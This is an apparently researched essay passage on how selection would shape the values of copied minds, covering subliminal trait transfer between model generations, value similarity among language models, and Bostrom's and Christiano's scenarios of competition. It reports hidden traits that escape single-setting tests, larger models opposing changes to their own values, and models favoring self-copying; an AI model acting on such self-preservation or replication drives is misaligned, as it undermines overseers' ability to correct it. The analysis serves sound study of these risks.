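Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait would last over several generations. They trained a small open model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it generated. They trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and repeated the process for ten generations in three separate lineages. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. That share fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

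After the large initial drop, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate. If a value faded by 10% a round, selection would need to raise its average by about 11% a round to make up for the loss, which is more than A's advantage over B could achieve. The 90% figure probably overstates how well this method passes on values, because the researchers chose two of the three lineages for the unusually large share of their teachers' output that passed the filter.

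Vo and colleagues also found that a model can carry a trait without showing it. When they removed the model's usual opening instruction, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted from the original model's toward that of the owl-loving teachers. An operator who tests copies in only one setting could therefore underestimate how much they have inherited.

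Other experiments suggest that this kind of inheritance is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on, and mostly disappeared when they tested the student with different instructions from those used in training. In one case, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when tested with its training instructions and 13% when tested with no instructions. Before training, it mentioned them in 9%.

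The transfer is also imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for particular colors, animals and cities, and measured how much more likely the students became to name each of 30 alternatives. In 75.3% of cases, another alternative gained more than the teacher's favorite. It was often closely related to the favorite. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald made its student more likely to say green. Selection for one value might therefore produce copies with a slightly different one.

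Repeated training could also strengthen a trait a little each time, which would change values even if every mind left the same number of copies. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as flattery and superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous ones' outputs. The traits mostly held steady or faded. A trait grew substantially stronger in only 12 of the 270 trials in which models learned from documents.

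The exception was a method that trained a model to prefer its own latest answers to the original model's answers. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, traits reliably grew stronger, sometimes until they reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the original weights, this growth mostly stopped. A firm that keeps updating one model on its users' preferences is using something closer to the first procedure.

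### Borrowing from other lineages

Each of these training methods can also carry values from one lineage to another. Hendrycks expects firms with weaker designs to copy stronger designs, and a firm can train its model on a rival's published answers. Boudry and Friederich point out that bacteria swap genes in a similar way. They argue that the more lineages borrow from each other, the more tangled their family tree becomes and the less natural selection explains.

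Borrowing weakens selection. Suppose A and B have equal shares and both retrain on a common pool of outputs, which moves each halfway toward the pool's average. The average share of income spent on ends other than copying is 2.5%, so after retraining A spends 1.25% on them and B spends 3.75%. This halves the gap between them and cuts the variance to a quarter of what it was. If each percentage point of spending still reduces the number of copies by the same amount, the selection term in the next round is also a quarter as large.

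But borrowing can spread a value faster than descent if everyone borrows from the winner. If B's owner notices that A is growing and retrains all of B's instances to spend like A, B's values disappear in a single round, whereas exact copying would take about ninety rounds to reduce them to 1%. The difference in copying matters here only because the owner noticed it and made the change.

Firms will usually want a rival's skills more than its values. If they could acquire the skills alone, values would spread less by hitchhiking. Subliminal learning gives reason to doubt that they always can, at least when both models descend from the same original. It works most consistently between such models, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes more recent work in which traits also passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects.

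## Find where differences in values come from and when they run out

Exact copying preserves the effect of each round of selection but adds no new values, so once one value has displaced the rest, selection has nothing left to act on. To estimate selection's effect, we need to know how much variation a population starts with, which biologists call standing variation, and how quickly new variation appears.

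### How A and B run out of differences

Let s again be B's disadvantage, 0.05, and let p be A's share of the 1,000 computers. The average mind leaves 1 − s(1 − p) copies for each one that an A mind leaves, so A's share after one round is p / (1 − s(1 − p)). Subtracting p gives the change:

Δp = sp(1 − p) / (1 − s(1 − p))

The denominator always lies between 0.95 and 1, so the change per round is roughly s × p × (1 − p).

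| A's share before the round | Computers A gains in the round |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 12.8 |
| 90% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 0.5 |

B's disadvantage is the same in every row. The only thing that changes is p(1 − p), the variance of a trait that each mind either has or lacks. Someone who saw A's share rise from 99% to 99.4% over ten rounds could wrongly conclude that spending on art hardly affects copying.

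The last few B minds matter if conditions change. Suppose art becomes profitable, so that A now leaves 95 copies for every 100 that B leaves. From a share of 1%, B needs about 90 rounds to get back to half. If no B minds remain, B can come back only if somebody kept the file. Storing an old template costs almost nothing, so a value can still be recoverable after it disappears from every running mind.

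### Fisher's theorem

The geneticist Ronald Fisher stated the general rule in 1930 and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection: selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the heritable variance in fitness. For exact copies it follows from the Price equation if we let the trait z be fitness itself. The covariance of w with itself is its variance, so

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

If A minds have a fitness of 1, B minds have a fitness of 0.95, and the two are equally common, then the average fitness is 0.975, the variance in fitness is 0.000625, and one round raises the average by about 0.00064.

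With more lineages, the theorem gives a rough idea of how long standing variation lasts. Suppose a thousand templates start with equal shares, and their growth per round follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. Average growth then rises by about 0.05², or 0.25%, per round. The best of a thousand is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, here 16%. At 0.25% a round, the average would catch up with the best template in about 65 rounds, though in practice it slows down as it gets close. Larger differences run out sooner. If the standard deviation were 20%, the gap would be four times as large but the average would rise sixteen times as fast, so it would catch up in only about 16 rounds.

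The theorem is narrower than its name suggests, because it leaves out changes to a mind's values after copying and, as Price explained in 1972, treats the environment as constant. If the number of computers is fixed at 1,000, the average mind leaves exactly one copy each round whatever the mix of minds, because tougher rivals cancel out any gain. Average fitness can even fall. In the earlier example, selection favored free riders in every round as they took over lineage B's training fund, but the lineage fell from 102.6 copies for every 100 of A's to 100.

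### The people who get scanned

For emulations, the standing variation comes from the people whose brains are scanned. One of Hanson's forecasts is a few hundred to a thousand people, but Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?* quotes him as suggesting that investors may copy only "dozens" of the most suitable humans.

A few dozen people would have most of the ordinary variation in values. A random sample of 30 keeps, on average, 29/30 of the population's variance in a trait such as generosity. But it usually misses rare values. If one person in a thousand has a certain value, there is a 97% chance that nobody in a random sample of 30 has it, and a 37% chance that nobody in a random sample of a thousand does.

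Bostrom argues that the most important value, a desire to make many copies of oneself, is probably present already. He writes that surely some people living today would upload if they could, make many copies, and give up leisure to make more. Even if everyone else prevented dangerous changes in their own copies, the descendants of these few would multiply and eventually dominate. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population.

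The arithmetic supports him, provided that willingness to copy leads to more copies. Suppose one of the 1,000 computers runs an A mind and the rest run B minds. A minds make up half the total after about 135 rounds. If A starts as one in a million, this takes about 270 rounds. Each tenfold reduction in A's starting share adds only about 45 rounds, so whether anyone with A's values gets scanned matters much more than how many such people there are.

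Chance could still eliminate them early. If the number of copies each instance leaves varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution, a single instance with A's advantage has only about a one in ten chance of founding a lasting lineage. Chance offers little protection, though, when the owner has saved the template and can try again. The people scanned also won't be a random sample, because someone eager to be copied is more likely to volunteer, and an investor who wants many copies is more likely to accept them.

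### New designs

Bostrom agrees that checks on copies can prevent accidental mutations, but he lists other sources of new variants. An emulation might buy mental modules from other minds and combine them with unexpected effects. It might enhance an ability, add a new one, or grow older and encounter new ideas. He thinks preventing all of this might require a completely static society that bans individual experiments and enhancement.

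Competition among developers adds variation in AI agents' values, because each developer chooses its own training data and rules. Customers add more through the instructions they give their agents. Hendrycks imagines one firm telling its agents not to break the law and a less responsible firm telling them not to get caught breaking it. A firm can write such instructions within minutes, without training the model.

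People can also redesign a mind on purpose, whereas genetic mutations arise without regard to whether they will help. A designer who thinks that a taste for art reduces how often a mind is copied can write a version without it, even if every existing mind has that taste. Hanson expects investors to choose among trillions of ways to tweak each emulation, but he thinks that at first most of the useful changes in behavior would come from strong and partly delusional self-control. The most-copied minds might then work like A while still wanting what B wants.

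Minds might also redesign themselves. Hendrycks suggests that AIs could edit their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and that the least constrained would improve fastest and drift furthest from their original design. But a mind that judges each edit by its present values has a reason to keep those values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a little evidence of this in *Utility Engineering*. When they asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values. Self-editing could therefore give minds many new skills without introducing many new values.

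Once the standing variation has run out, the arrival of new designs limits how fast a population can change. If designers release one version with a 5% advantage every thousand rounds, average fitness can't rise by more than about 5% per thousand rounds in the long run, however well each copy preserves its original.

### Values that spread with skills

Copying a mind copies its whole file, so a template that outcompetes others on skill also spreads its values. This hitchhiking can greatly change how common a value is, even when the value itself has no effect on copying.

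Suppose ten templates each run on 100 of the 1,000 computers. One is better at accounting and leaves 110 copies for every 100 left by each of the others. Because of choices their developers made, three of the ten think that people should not eat meat. The subject never comes up at work and doesn't affect how many copies any template leaves.

After 71 rounds, the best accountant has 99% of the computers. If it is one of the three that oppose eating meat, that opinion has gone from 30% of minds to more than 99%. If it isn't, the opinion has fallen to about 0.3%. If accounting skill and views on meat are unrelated, there is a 30% chance of the first outcome and a 70% chance of the second, so the expected share is still about 30%. Across a hundred separate markets, the opinion would almost take over in some and almost vanish in others, with no overall trend, but in a single world market only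 one of those outcomes would happen.

Values that reduce copying can spread in the same way. If the best accountant also spends 5% of its income on art and nobody else does, it leaves 110 × 0.95, or 104.5, copies for every 100 that a rival leaves. Its copies still take over, and soon nearly every mind spends money on art. Selection can't remove the habit until somebody recombines modules or retrains a mind to produce a version with the accounting skill but without the taste for art.

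### Improvements that get in each other's way

A version with A's advantage over B takes about 270 rounds to spread from one computer in a thousand to 999 in a thousand. Each improvement can finish spreading before the next appears if they arrive further apart than that. Otherwise, several improved lineages compete at once and, in a population that can't recombine them, hold each other back, which biologists call clonal interference.

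Suppose 980 of the computers run ordinary minds, ten run lineage C, which plans better, and ten run lineage D, which is cheaper to run. For every 100 copies that an ordinary mind leaves, C leaves 110 and D leaves 112. Without D, C would have taken over. Instead, it rises to about 24% of the computers after 55 rounds and then declines. C also slows D's spread. Against ordinary minds alone, D would have reached 90% of the computers in about 60 rounds, but competing with C as well, it needs about 122.

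A mind with both improvements would leave about 123 copies for every 100 that an ordinary mind leaves (1.10 × 1.12 = 1.232). If C and D can't borrow from each other, one of them has to discover the other's improvement independently to have both. A developer with access to both could try to combine them right away, so clonal interference should be strongest between firms that keep their methods secret. Clonal interference also preserves differences in values for longer, because C and D have different values and neither can quickly displace the other.

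### How alike the values of language models are

Researchers can already measure some of this variation in language models. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They used the choices to calculate a score, or utility, for each outcome. Models that did better on a standard test of knowledge had more similar utilities. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data is the cause, though they didn't test this. If they are right, models can come to share values without any of them outcompeting the others.

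Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found even closer agreement between models. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, in which each possible action expressed one of ten basic values, such as security, power or benevolence. They counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. The correlation between any two models' profiles was 0.99 to 1.00. Among 47 Americans who answered some of the same questions, correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

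That comparison exaggerates the contrast. Each person answered only about 107 questions, while most models answered all 15,000 in five wordings. With 107 answers, the share of choices that go to a given value averages 10%, with a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, enough to make two people with the same values look different. The average profiles of the people and the models also had a correlation of 0.99. Two language models wrote the possible actions, and the actions for some values may have been better advice. If so, anyone who answered enough questions would end up with much the same profile.

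In a larger comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. These models also clustered tightly, at the edge of the human range, and most were further from every country than the two most different countries were from each other. But the models resembled different types of people. DeepSeek's chat model and several GPT models matched people who value novelty, power and independence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched people who value power but have little interest in novelty.

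Harder choices reveal more differences between models. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests in which two respectable values conflict. One was for a confident paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its costs. At least two of the 12 models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged widely on over 70,000. Priorities also differed consistently by developer, with Claude models giving priority to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency.

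The researchers designed these requests to provoke disagreement, so the counts don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. But the counts are consistent with the high correlations, because models can agree that saving a life matters more than receiving money and still differ over how much honesty to give up for a persuasive paragraph. Since the broad priorities hardly vary, selection among today's models would have to act mostly on these finer differences.

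Some of the differences may come from the task a model is doing rather than from the model itself. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated a smaller version of Mazeika and colleagues' experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, and had the models choose between outcomes during different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But on average 60.8% of a model's outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them when it had no particular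 task. Two firms that use the same model for different work may therefore see different values, but copying the weights would not pass on that difference.

Stated preferences may also have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for outcomes the models had ranked highly in only 51.2% of comparisons, which is about chance. The judges could detect extra effort, since they preferred the work models did after simply being urged to do well in 76.8% of comparisons. But work for plainly harmful causes won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no stated cause. So at least some values affect the quality of a model's work, and could in principle affect how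 many copies its owner makes.

How similar models' ideas seem depends on what they are compared with. A 2025 paper on the "Artificial Hivemind" reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but there were also dozens of rarer comparisons. They also note that the original paper measured similarity against answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to the same prompt look alike even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs passed the original paper's threshold for similarity. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, but nobody had measured how similar human answers would be.

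Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting alone could make the answers more varied. A single template may therefore contain variation that its usual answers don't reveal, and an operator can turn that variation into new templates by changing the instructions. But a developer who never draws out the variation can't select on it. Likewise, people can't choose a value that none of the answers on offer expresses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that models' answers are so alike that the usual way of collecting people's preferences fails to capture how much those preferences differ.

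Other studies have looked at mistakes instead of values. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models tend to make more similar errors. A mistake that every lineage makes hurts them all about equally, so it does little to change their shares.

Selection shifts the average of a trait in proportion to the trait's variance, so it acts much more slowly when models have similar values. If the standard deviation of some value were a tenth as large among models as among people, each round of selection would move the average only a hundredth as far, given the same effect on copying per unit of the trait.

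None of these similarity measurements deals specifically with willingness to make copies, the difference that matters in Bostrom's argument. In a preliminary attempt to measure it, Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much each would help an AI to reproduce and how similar the copies would be to it, then correlated these scores with the models' utilities. The correlations were moderately positive and exceeded 0.5 for some models. The utilities are again based on stated preferences, so the correlations don't show that any model would use its resources to copy itself. But they suggest that AI developers, like people who scan brains, may start with a population in which some members already have a preference for making copies.

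## Estimate how much a value changes the number of copies

A preference for making copies will spread only if the minds that have it end up with more copies. The preference has to change what a mind does, and that behavior has to change how many copies somebody makes of it. The slope in the Price equation is the product of these two effects. Suppose each extra point on a scale of love for music makes a mind spend another 2% of its income on concerts, and each 1% spent on concerts reduces its number of copies by 1%. The slope is then −2% per point. If either effect is zero, the slope is zero, however strongly the mind holds the value.

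We can't assume that the first effect occurs. For example, the language models that Zhou and Ackerman studied wrote hardly any better for causes they had ranked high, so selecting the best writers among them would have done little to favor one of those preferences over another.

### Six values that might affect copying

Humans have only a weak desire for offspring as such. Bostrom points out that anyone who wanted as many as possible would donate sperm or eggs, and few people do. Some groups' values come closer to such a desire. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman in a 1953 study that Bostrom cites. Another study he cites found that Catholic women had about 20% more reproductive success than women of other religions. That gap is about four times A's lead over B, though religious values may not account for all of it.

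A digital mind that wants to be copied can spend its savings on computers and accept any job that involves copying. But if an employer pays for the computers, the mind may only need to be willing. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one commenter argues that if many people would agree to have copies who earn low wages, employers don't need to be very selective to find them. Another adds that people who don't identify with their copies might agree most readily.

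Eagerness to copy matters more when minds pay for their own copies. In an example from the same discussion, most minds make one copy a year, and a few make an extra one every ten years. If the originals keep running, the first group multiplies by 2 each year and the second by about 2.1, a 5% advantage that is about the same as A's.

Which desire spreads also depends on what people copy. A commenter on *On Evolved Values* (2021) agrees that selection will probably lead to beings that consciously pursue their own long-run fitness, but warns that this may not mean wanting more descendants. The right measure of fitness depends on how reproduction works. If firms keep training new models to an old specification, a model that wants more instances of its own weights is pursuing the wrong measure of fitness.

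When instances accept deletion, their computers can run new copies, as in Shulman's superorganisms. This helps a lineage only if its instances accept their own deletion but not the deletion of their template, since a lineage may disappear if someone erases its template. And when other computers are idle, new copies don't need the ones that deletion frees.

If pay is proportional to hours, a mind that takes 5% of its time off earns 5% less and is in the same position as B, unless the rest makes it work better. But a copied mind can get much of the benefit of rest with little time off. Suppose an emulation takes a week's holiday, and its owner then saves its state and runs a thousand copies for a week of work each. All the copies start out rested, and the holiday takes up only about 0.1% of the total running time. Selection would therefore act weakly against a need for rest and much more strongly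 against a wish to spend time resting.

A digital mind that saves instead of consuming can eventually make more copies because its wealth compounds. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) observes in *Why might the future be good?* that more patient investors earn higher returns and eventually own much of the wealth. But a mind leaves no descendants if it never spends its savings on computers to run copies, or if someone else takes those savings first.

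Members who are loyal to their lineage can pass their earnings to a common fund, and the lineage can spend less on guarding against them. One commenter in *Superintelligence 18* thinks that evolved human brains would resist giving their labor away. Another replies that the employer might be the emulation's own clan, which makes the gift close to helping kin. A third notes that minds on near-subsistence wages have little to give. If a mind earns 100 and needs 98 to keep running, even perfect loyalty can add only 2 to the fund. Most of the benefit would then have to come from cheaper supervision, and free riders can remove that benefit too.

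For today's AI agents, pleasing customers affects the number of copies most directly, because customers' spending helps determine how many instances run. But a mind can please customers without caring about them. If customers see only the result, they select for skill at pleasing them, and any values in the same template spread with that skill.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom describes two futures in which competition removes much of what people value. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", it becomes possible to split emulations into modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more. An emulation might rent an arithmetic module, then a language module, and finally one that reads its goals and makes its decisions. Emulations that prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient and lose out to competitors.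 The result could be a rich, complex economy with no conscious beings in it.

Each step of outsourcing might seem worthwhile at the time, but an emulation that outsources 1% of its remaining abilities per step has about 37% of its original abilities after 100 steps and about 1% after 460.

Bostrom admits that the most efficient unit might be about as complex as a human mind, for instance if a mathematics module has to fit one particular language module, but he sees no good reason to be confident of this. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises another possibility, that any intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. Nobody knows whether this is true, but if it is, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing a useful ability.

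In Bostrom's second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may well be conscious, but repetitive work replaces art, games and friendship because work leads to more copies. This is an extreme case of the difference between A and B.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that such pleasures would survive as displays that prove a mind's qualities by using up resources. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy because a sick bird couldn't sustain one, and human art and humor may partly serve a similar purpose. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and copying needs no mate. Second, digital minds might have easier ways to prove their qualities, such as letting an auditor inspect them, much as lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches. Third, the displays that survive might not be worth having. He cites the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people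 of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth.

Bostrom also distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". Minds that keep their consciousness and hobbies, which he calls eudaemonic agents, might gradually lose all their resources. Or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth kept falling. The second outcome happens to B when hardware is unlimited. Bostrom would still call it a disaster, because the other minds would take up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

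The second scenario assumes that work and enjoyment compete for the same hours. If designers can make a mind enjoy its work, enjoyment doesn't reduce the number of copies, although art and friendship might still disappear. The long hours might also end once every lineage has turned the matter it can reach into computers, because extra work would then produce no extra copies. That would leave time for fun, unless hostile neighbors made constant defense necessary. Storing a taste for fun would take few resources, but even that could matter if the competition lasted through enough rounds of copying.

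The minds that work also don't have to be the ones that enjoy the results. Carlsmith separates labor, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the labor, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. A lineage could run workers that never rest and spend the profits on other minds that do nothing but play. This would protect play from competition among workers, but it would still leave less money for copying.

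### Copying now and spending later

Bostrom notes that groups that expect to lose a competition may cut back on their pleasures before their rivals overrun them. A mind that does this keeps its old values but behaves as if it cared only about growth.

Suppose a patient lineage, P, loves art as much as B does but spends nothing on it yet. P copies as fast as A, so if P and A start with 500 computers each, they still have 500 each after ninety rounds, apart from luck. In P's place, B would have about 10. Over those ninety rounds, B would spend about as much on art as 680 computers earn in one round. If the competition then ended, P could exceed that total within three rounds by spending half its income on art.

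Christiano argues that almost any goal gives a mind the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend them. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has these reasons just as much as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Selection therefore favors patience but doesn't favor self-interest over altruism. Among equally patient minds, values would stay in roughly their original proportions.

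He gives two reasons why evolution hasn't worked this way so far. Animals, including humans, rarely plan backward from a distant goal, so they need drives that make them multiply in the short term. Humans also can't reliably pass on their values. For example, a foundation has to hire new staff to grow, and its values drift toward those of the people it can hire. Digital minds could overcome the first obstacle if they could plan far enough ahead, and the second if they kept their values after copying.

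*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) applies a similar idea to AIs with goals their makers did not intend. The assumption is that whatever such an AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. The influence must be flexible, meaning its owner can decide later how to use it. The name comes from a proof about certain games, in which the first player can borrow any winning strategy the second player might have.

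A value can have a tiny effect on copying if acting on it is postponed. Two civilizations might send self-copying probes to other galaxies, with one adding instructions to create happy lives when the race is over. If the extra data slow its probes by one part in a trillion, they will be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after traveling 10 billion light-years. Differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. This argument depends on the race ending, since even a trillionth would eventually be decisive in an endless race. The race would end because the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach.

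If competition never ends, P can never start spending without falling behind as B did, even if waiting itself puts it at no disadvantage. Its love of art could then survive in every copy without ever producing a painting.

### When postponement fails

Most human preferences are about the near future, so Christiano expects them to lose influence. Assuming that minds are patient therefore excludes many values that selection would act against. A mind that values art next year at 10% less than art now will wait only if its investments grow by more than 11% a year. As computers become scarce and growth slows, the less patient minds start spending first, and their share of resources falls.

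Christiano thinks human impatience may give AIs a one-time advantage without changing the later competition. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, objects that people could still lose much of the universe's potential value. Suppose people and AIs start with equal resources, and the AIs invest everything for the long run while people invest only a fifth. People then have one-sixth of the long-run investment instead of half. Strategy stealing, in which people copy the AIs' strategy, preserves that share but doesn't restore what they lost.

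Waiting also requires secure property, because P gains nothing if somebody takes its computers before it spends the income. Bostrom worries about open robbery and about powerful minds influencing governments to change the law in their favor. He doesn't assume the less efficient side would always lose, since some of its members might join a winning alliance that can make permanent commitments.

In space, much depends on whether defense is easier than attack. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that it is, and so estimates that leaving the most aggressive competitors unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about how wars in space would go. If attack is easier, P may have to keep building weapons, which leaves fewer resources for art no matter how long it waits.

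The competitors also need to be equally skilled. Wei Dai points out in the discussion of Christiano's essay that people might not understand an AI's strategy well enough to imitate it. Christiano answers that people could have their own AIs, which would gather resources and leave people in control of those resources. Carlsmith calls the extra cost of making an AI pursue what its owner wants an alignment tax. The tax may be higher for some values than others, since it is easier to train an AI to maximize clicks than to do good. A commenter on Christiano's earlier essay adds that minds built to keep their values stable might be less efficient than other designs.

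Even among equally skilled minds, some values are a disadvantage from the start. A lineage that refuses to lie can't postpone acting on that value, because the opportunities to profit from lying arise now. Carlsmith lists several other disadvantages. A mind may reject a profitable strategy because it causes suffering, or spend resources on protecting fragile biological humans or preventing changes in its values that a rival doesn't mind. It may also lose time by thinking carefully while a less cautious rival acts. Some values may also be harder to persuade others to adopt.

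His most worrying case is a value system he compares to locusts, in which growing and consuming resources as fast as possible is the goal in itself. Even an AI that wants nothing but paperclips has a reason not to destroy a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, because it could turn that galaxy into paperclips. A locust has no such reason, so if destroying galaxies gives an advantage, nobody who wants to use them for something else can fully imitate a locust.

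This also affects whether agreements can help. If A secretly wants to build sculptures one day, A and P can agree that each will spend 5% of its income on art now, and neither will fall behind the other. Carlsmith hopes that many wasteful races will end in such agreements. But if A wants growth for its own sake, it has little to gain from an agreement. Unless somebody can restrain A, P can then either keep postponing its spending to match A's pace, or spend now and lose computers.

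### The cost-share rule

If lineages are equally skilled and the number of copies is proportional to what they spend on copying, a value's disadvantage per round is the share of resources that it leads a lineage to permanently withhold from copying, which is 5% for B. Money that comes back as higher income doesn't count as withheld, and neither does money that a lineage invests in growth until the competition is over.

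| What the lineage does each round | Copies left per 100 that A leaves | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 5% of its income on art (B) | 95 | 5% |
| Spends 5% on art, which raises its income by 2% | 96.9 | 3.1% |
| Turns down jobs worth 3% of its income because they involve lying | 97 | 3% |
| Spends 1% on checking copies for changed values | 99 | 1% |
| Postpones all spending on art (P) | 100 | 0% |

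The first three rows could all describe kind, art-loving minds, so we can't tell much from a value's name about how it affects the number of copies. To estimate the disadvantage, we need to know how many resources a lineage uses because of the value and how much of that it gets back. The fourth lineage may do better in the long run than the table suggests, because more than 1% of its copies might change each round if it didn't check them. The rule also assumes that a lineage's own resources determine how many copies it leaves. A customer or developer who pays for copies may favor a value that would otherwise leave a lineage with fewer of them.

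The resources in the rule include whatever a lineage already owns. In the running example, the lineages have to pay for every copy again each round, so 5% of B's income is 5% of everything it could put into copying. The disadvantage is smaller if the computers last and instances keep running on them. If a lineage that invests all its income can add 10% to its computers each round, and both lineages start with 100 computers, A grows to 110 and B, which still spends 5% of its income on art, grows to 109.5. B's disadvantage is then only about 0.45% per round.

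## Allow for cheap copies and the missing quantity–quality tradeoff

The cost-share rule gives the share of a lineage's resources that a value keeps the lineage from spending on copies. How many copies the lineage can make with the rest depends on the resources each good copy requires, and therefore on how far the quantity–quality tradeoff applies.

### Families and clutches

Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, explain the tradeoff without assuming anything special about what parents want. Suppose a family has n children and buys q units of "quality" (education, for example) for each, at a price of k per unit, so it spends knq in total. One more child costs kq, which is higher for parents who buy more quality per child. One more unit of quality per child costs kn, because the parents buy it for every child.

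In a more general version, the family's spending on children is

mn + knq + tq

The first term covers costs that depend only on the number of children, such as maternity care. The last covers costs that depend only on quality, such as some kinds of training at home, or clothes that younger children can reuse. Becker and Lewis assume the last term matters less than the first.

For copied minds, training belongs in the last term, because an owner pays for it once and every copy has it. If k is zero, an extra copy costs m no matter how well trained it is, and extra training costs t per unit no matter how many copies there are. More copies also make training a better investment, since they all benefit from it.

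Biologists found a similar tradeoff in birds. The ornithologist David Lack argued that natural selection sets clutch size at the largest number of young that parents can feed on average. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) describes how Lack and later researchers tested this by moving hatchlings between nests. In some experiments, unaltered broods produced the most survivors, as Lack predicted, but in others enlarged broods produced more. Kestrels with enlarged broods raised more young that season but were less likely to survive and breed again.

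*Trade‐offs in avian parental care* (McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 studies of this kind, covering 31 species. Parents gave more care to enlarged broods and less to reduced ones, but they changed their care less after an enlargement than after a reduction of the same relative size. Some birds can also put more into both reproduction and their own survival. According to *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, clutch sizes differ within a species because parents differ in quality, and the effect on parents' survival doesn't explain the variation.

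The tradeoff is weaker in humans than one might expect. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that in societies with high birth rates, large families often lose more children, but only one study found that the parents with the most births ended up with fewer surviving children, so an extra child usually added a descendant. They think the tradeoff did more to shape human bodies. Women normally have one baby at a time after a long pregnancy, and breastfeeding delays the next. Copying removes these limits too.

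Galor and Moav (2002), in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, asked whether selection favors parents who want many children or parents who want well-educated ones. In their model, it depends on income. Suppose, using invented figures that follow the model, that each child has one parent, raising a child takes 10% of the parent's time, and educating it takes another 5%. Parents must first work enough to feed themselves. If an uneducated parent has 10% of their time left, they can raise one uneducated child. An educated parent earns more, so they might have 20% left and raise 1.33 educated children. The preference for education therefore spreads. But if everyone becomes rich enough to spend 30% of their time on children, parents who skip education have three children each and those who provide it have two, so selection reverses.

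Galor and Moav suggest that selection for education helped start the Industrial Revolution, though they admit that this is hard to confirm with historical data. A digital lineage that copies trained minds doesn't have to choose between numbers and education, because it gets the higher income that education brings with hardly any loss of numbers.

### The opportunity for selection

Biologists measure how much room selection has to act with the opportunity for selection:

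I = Var(w) / w̄²

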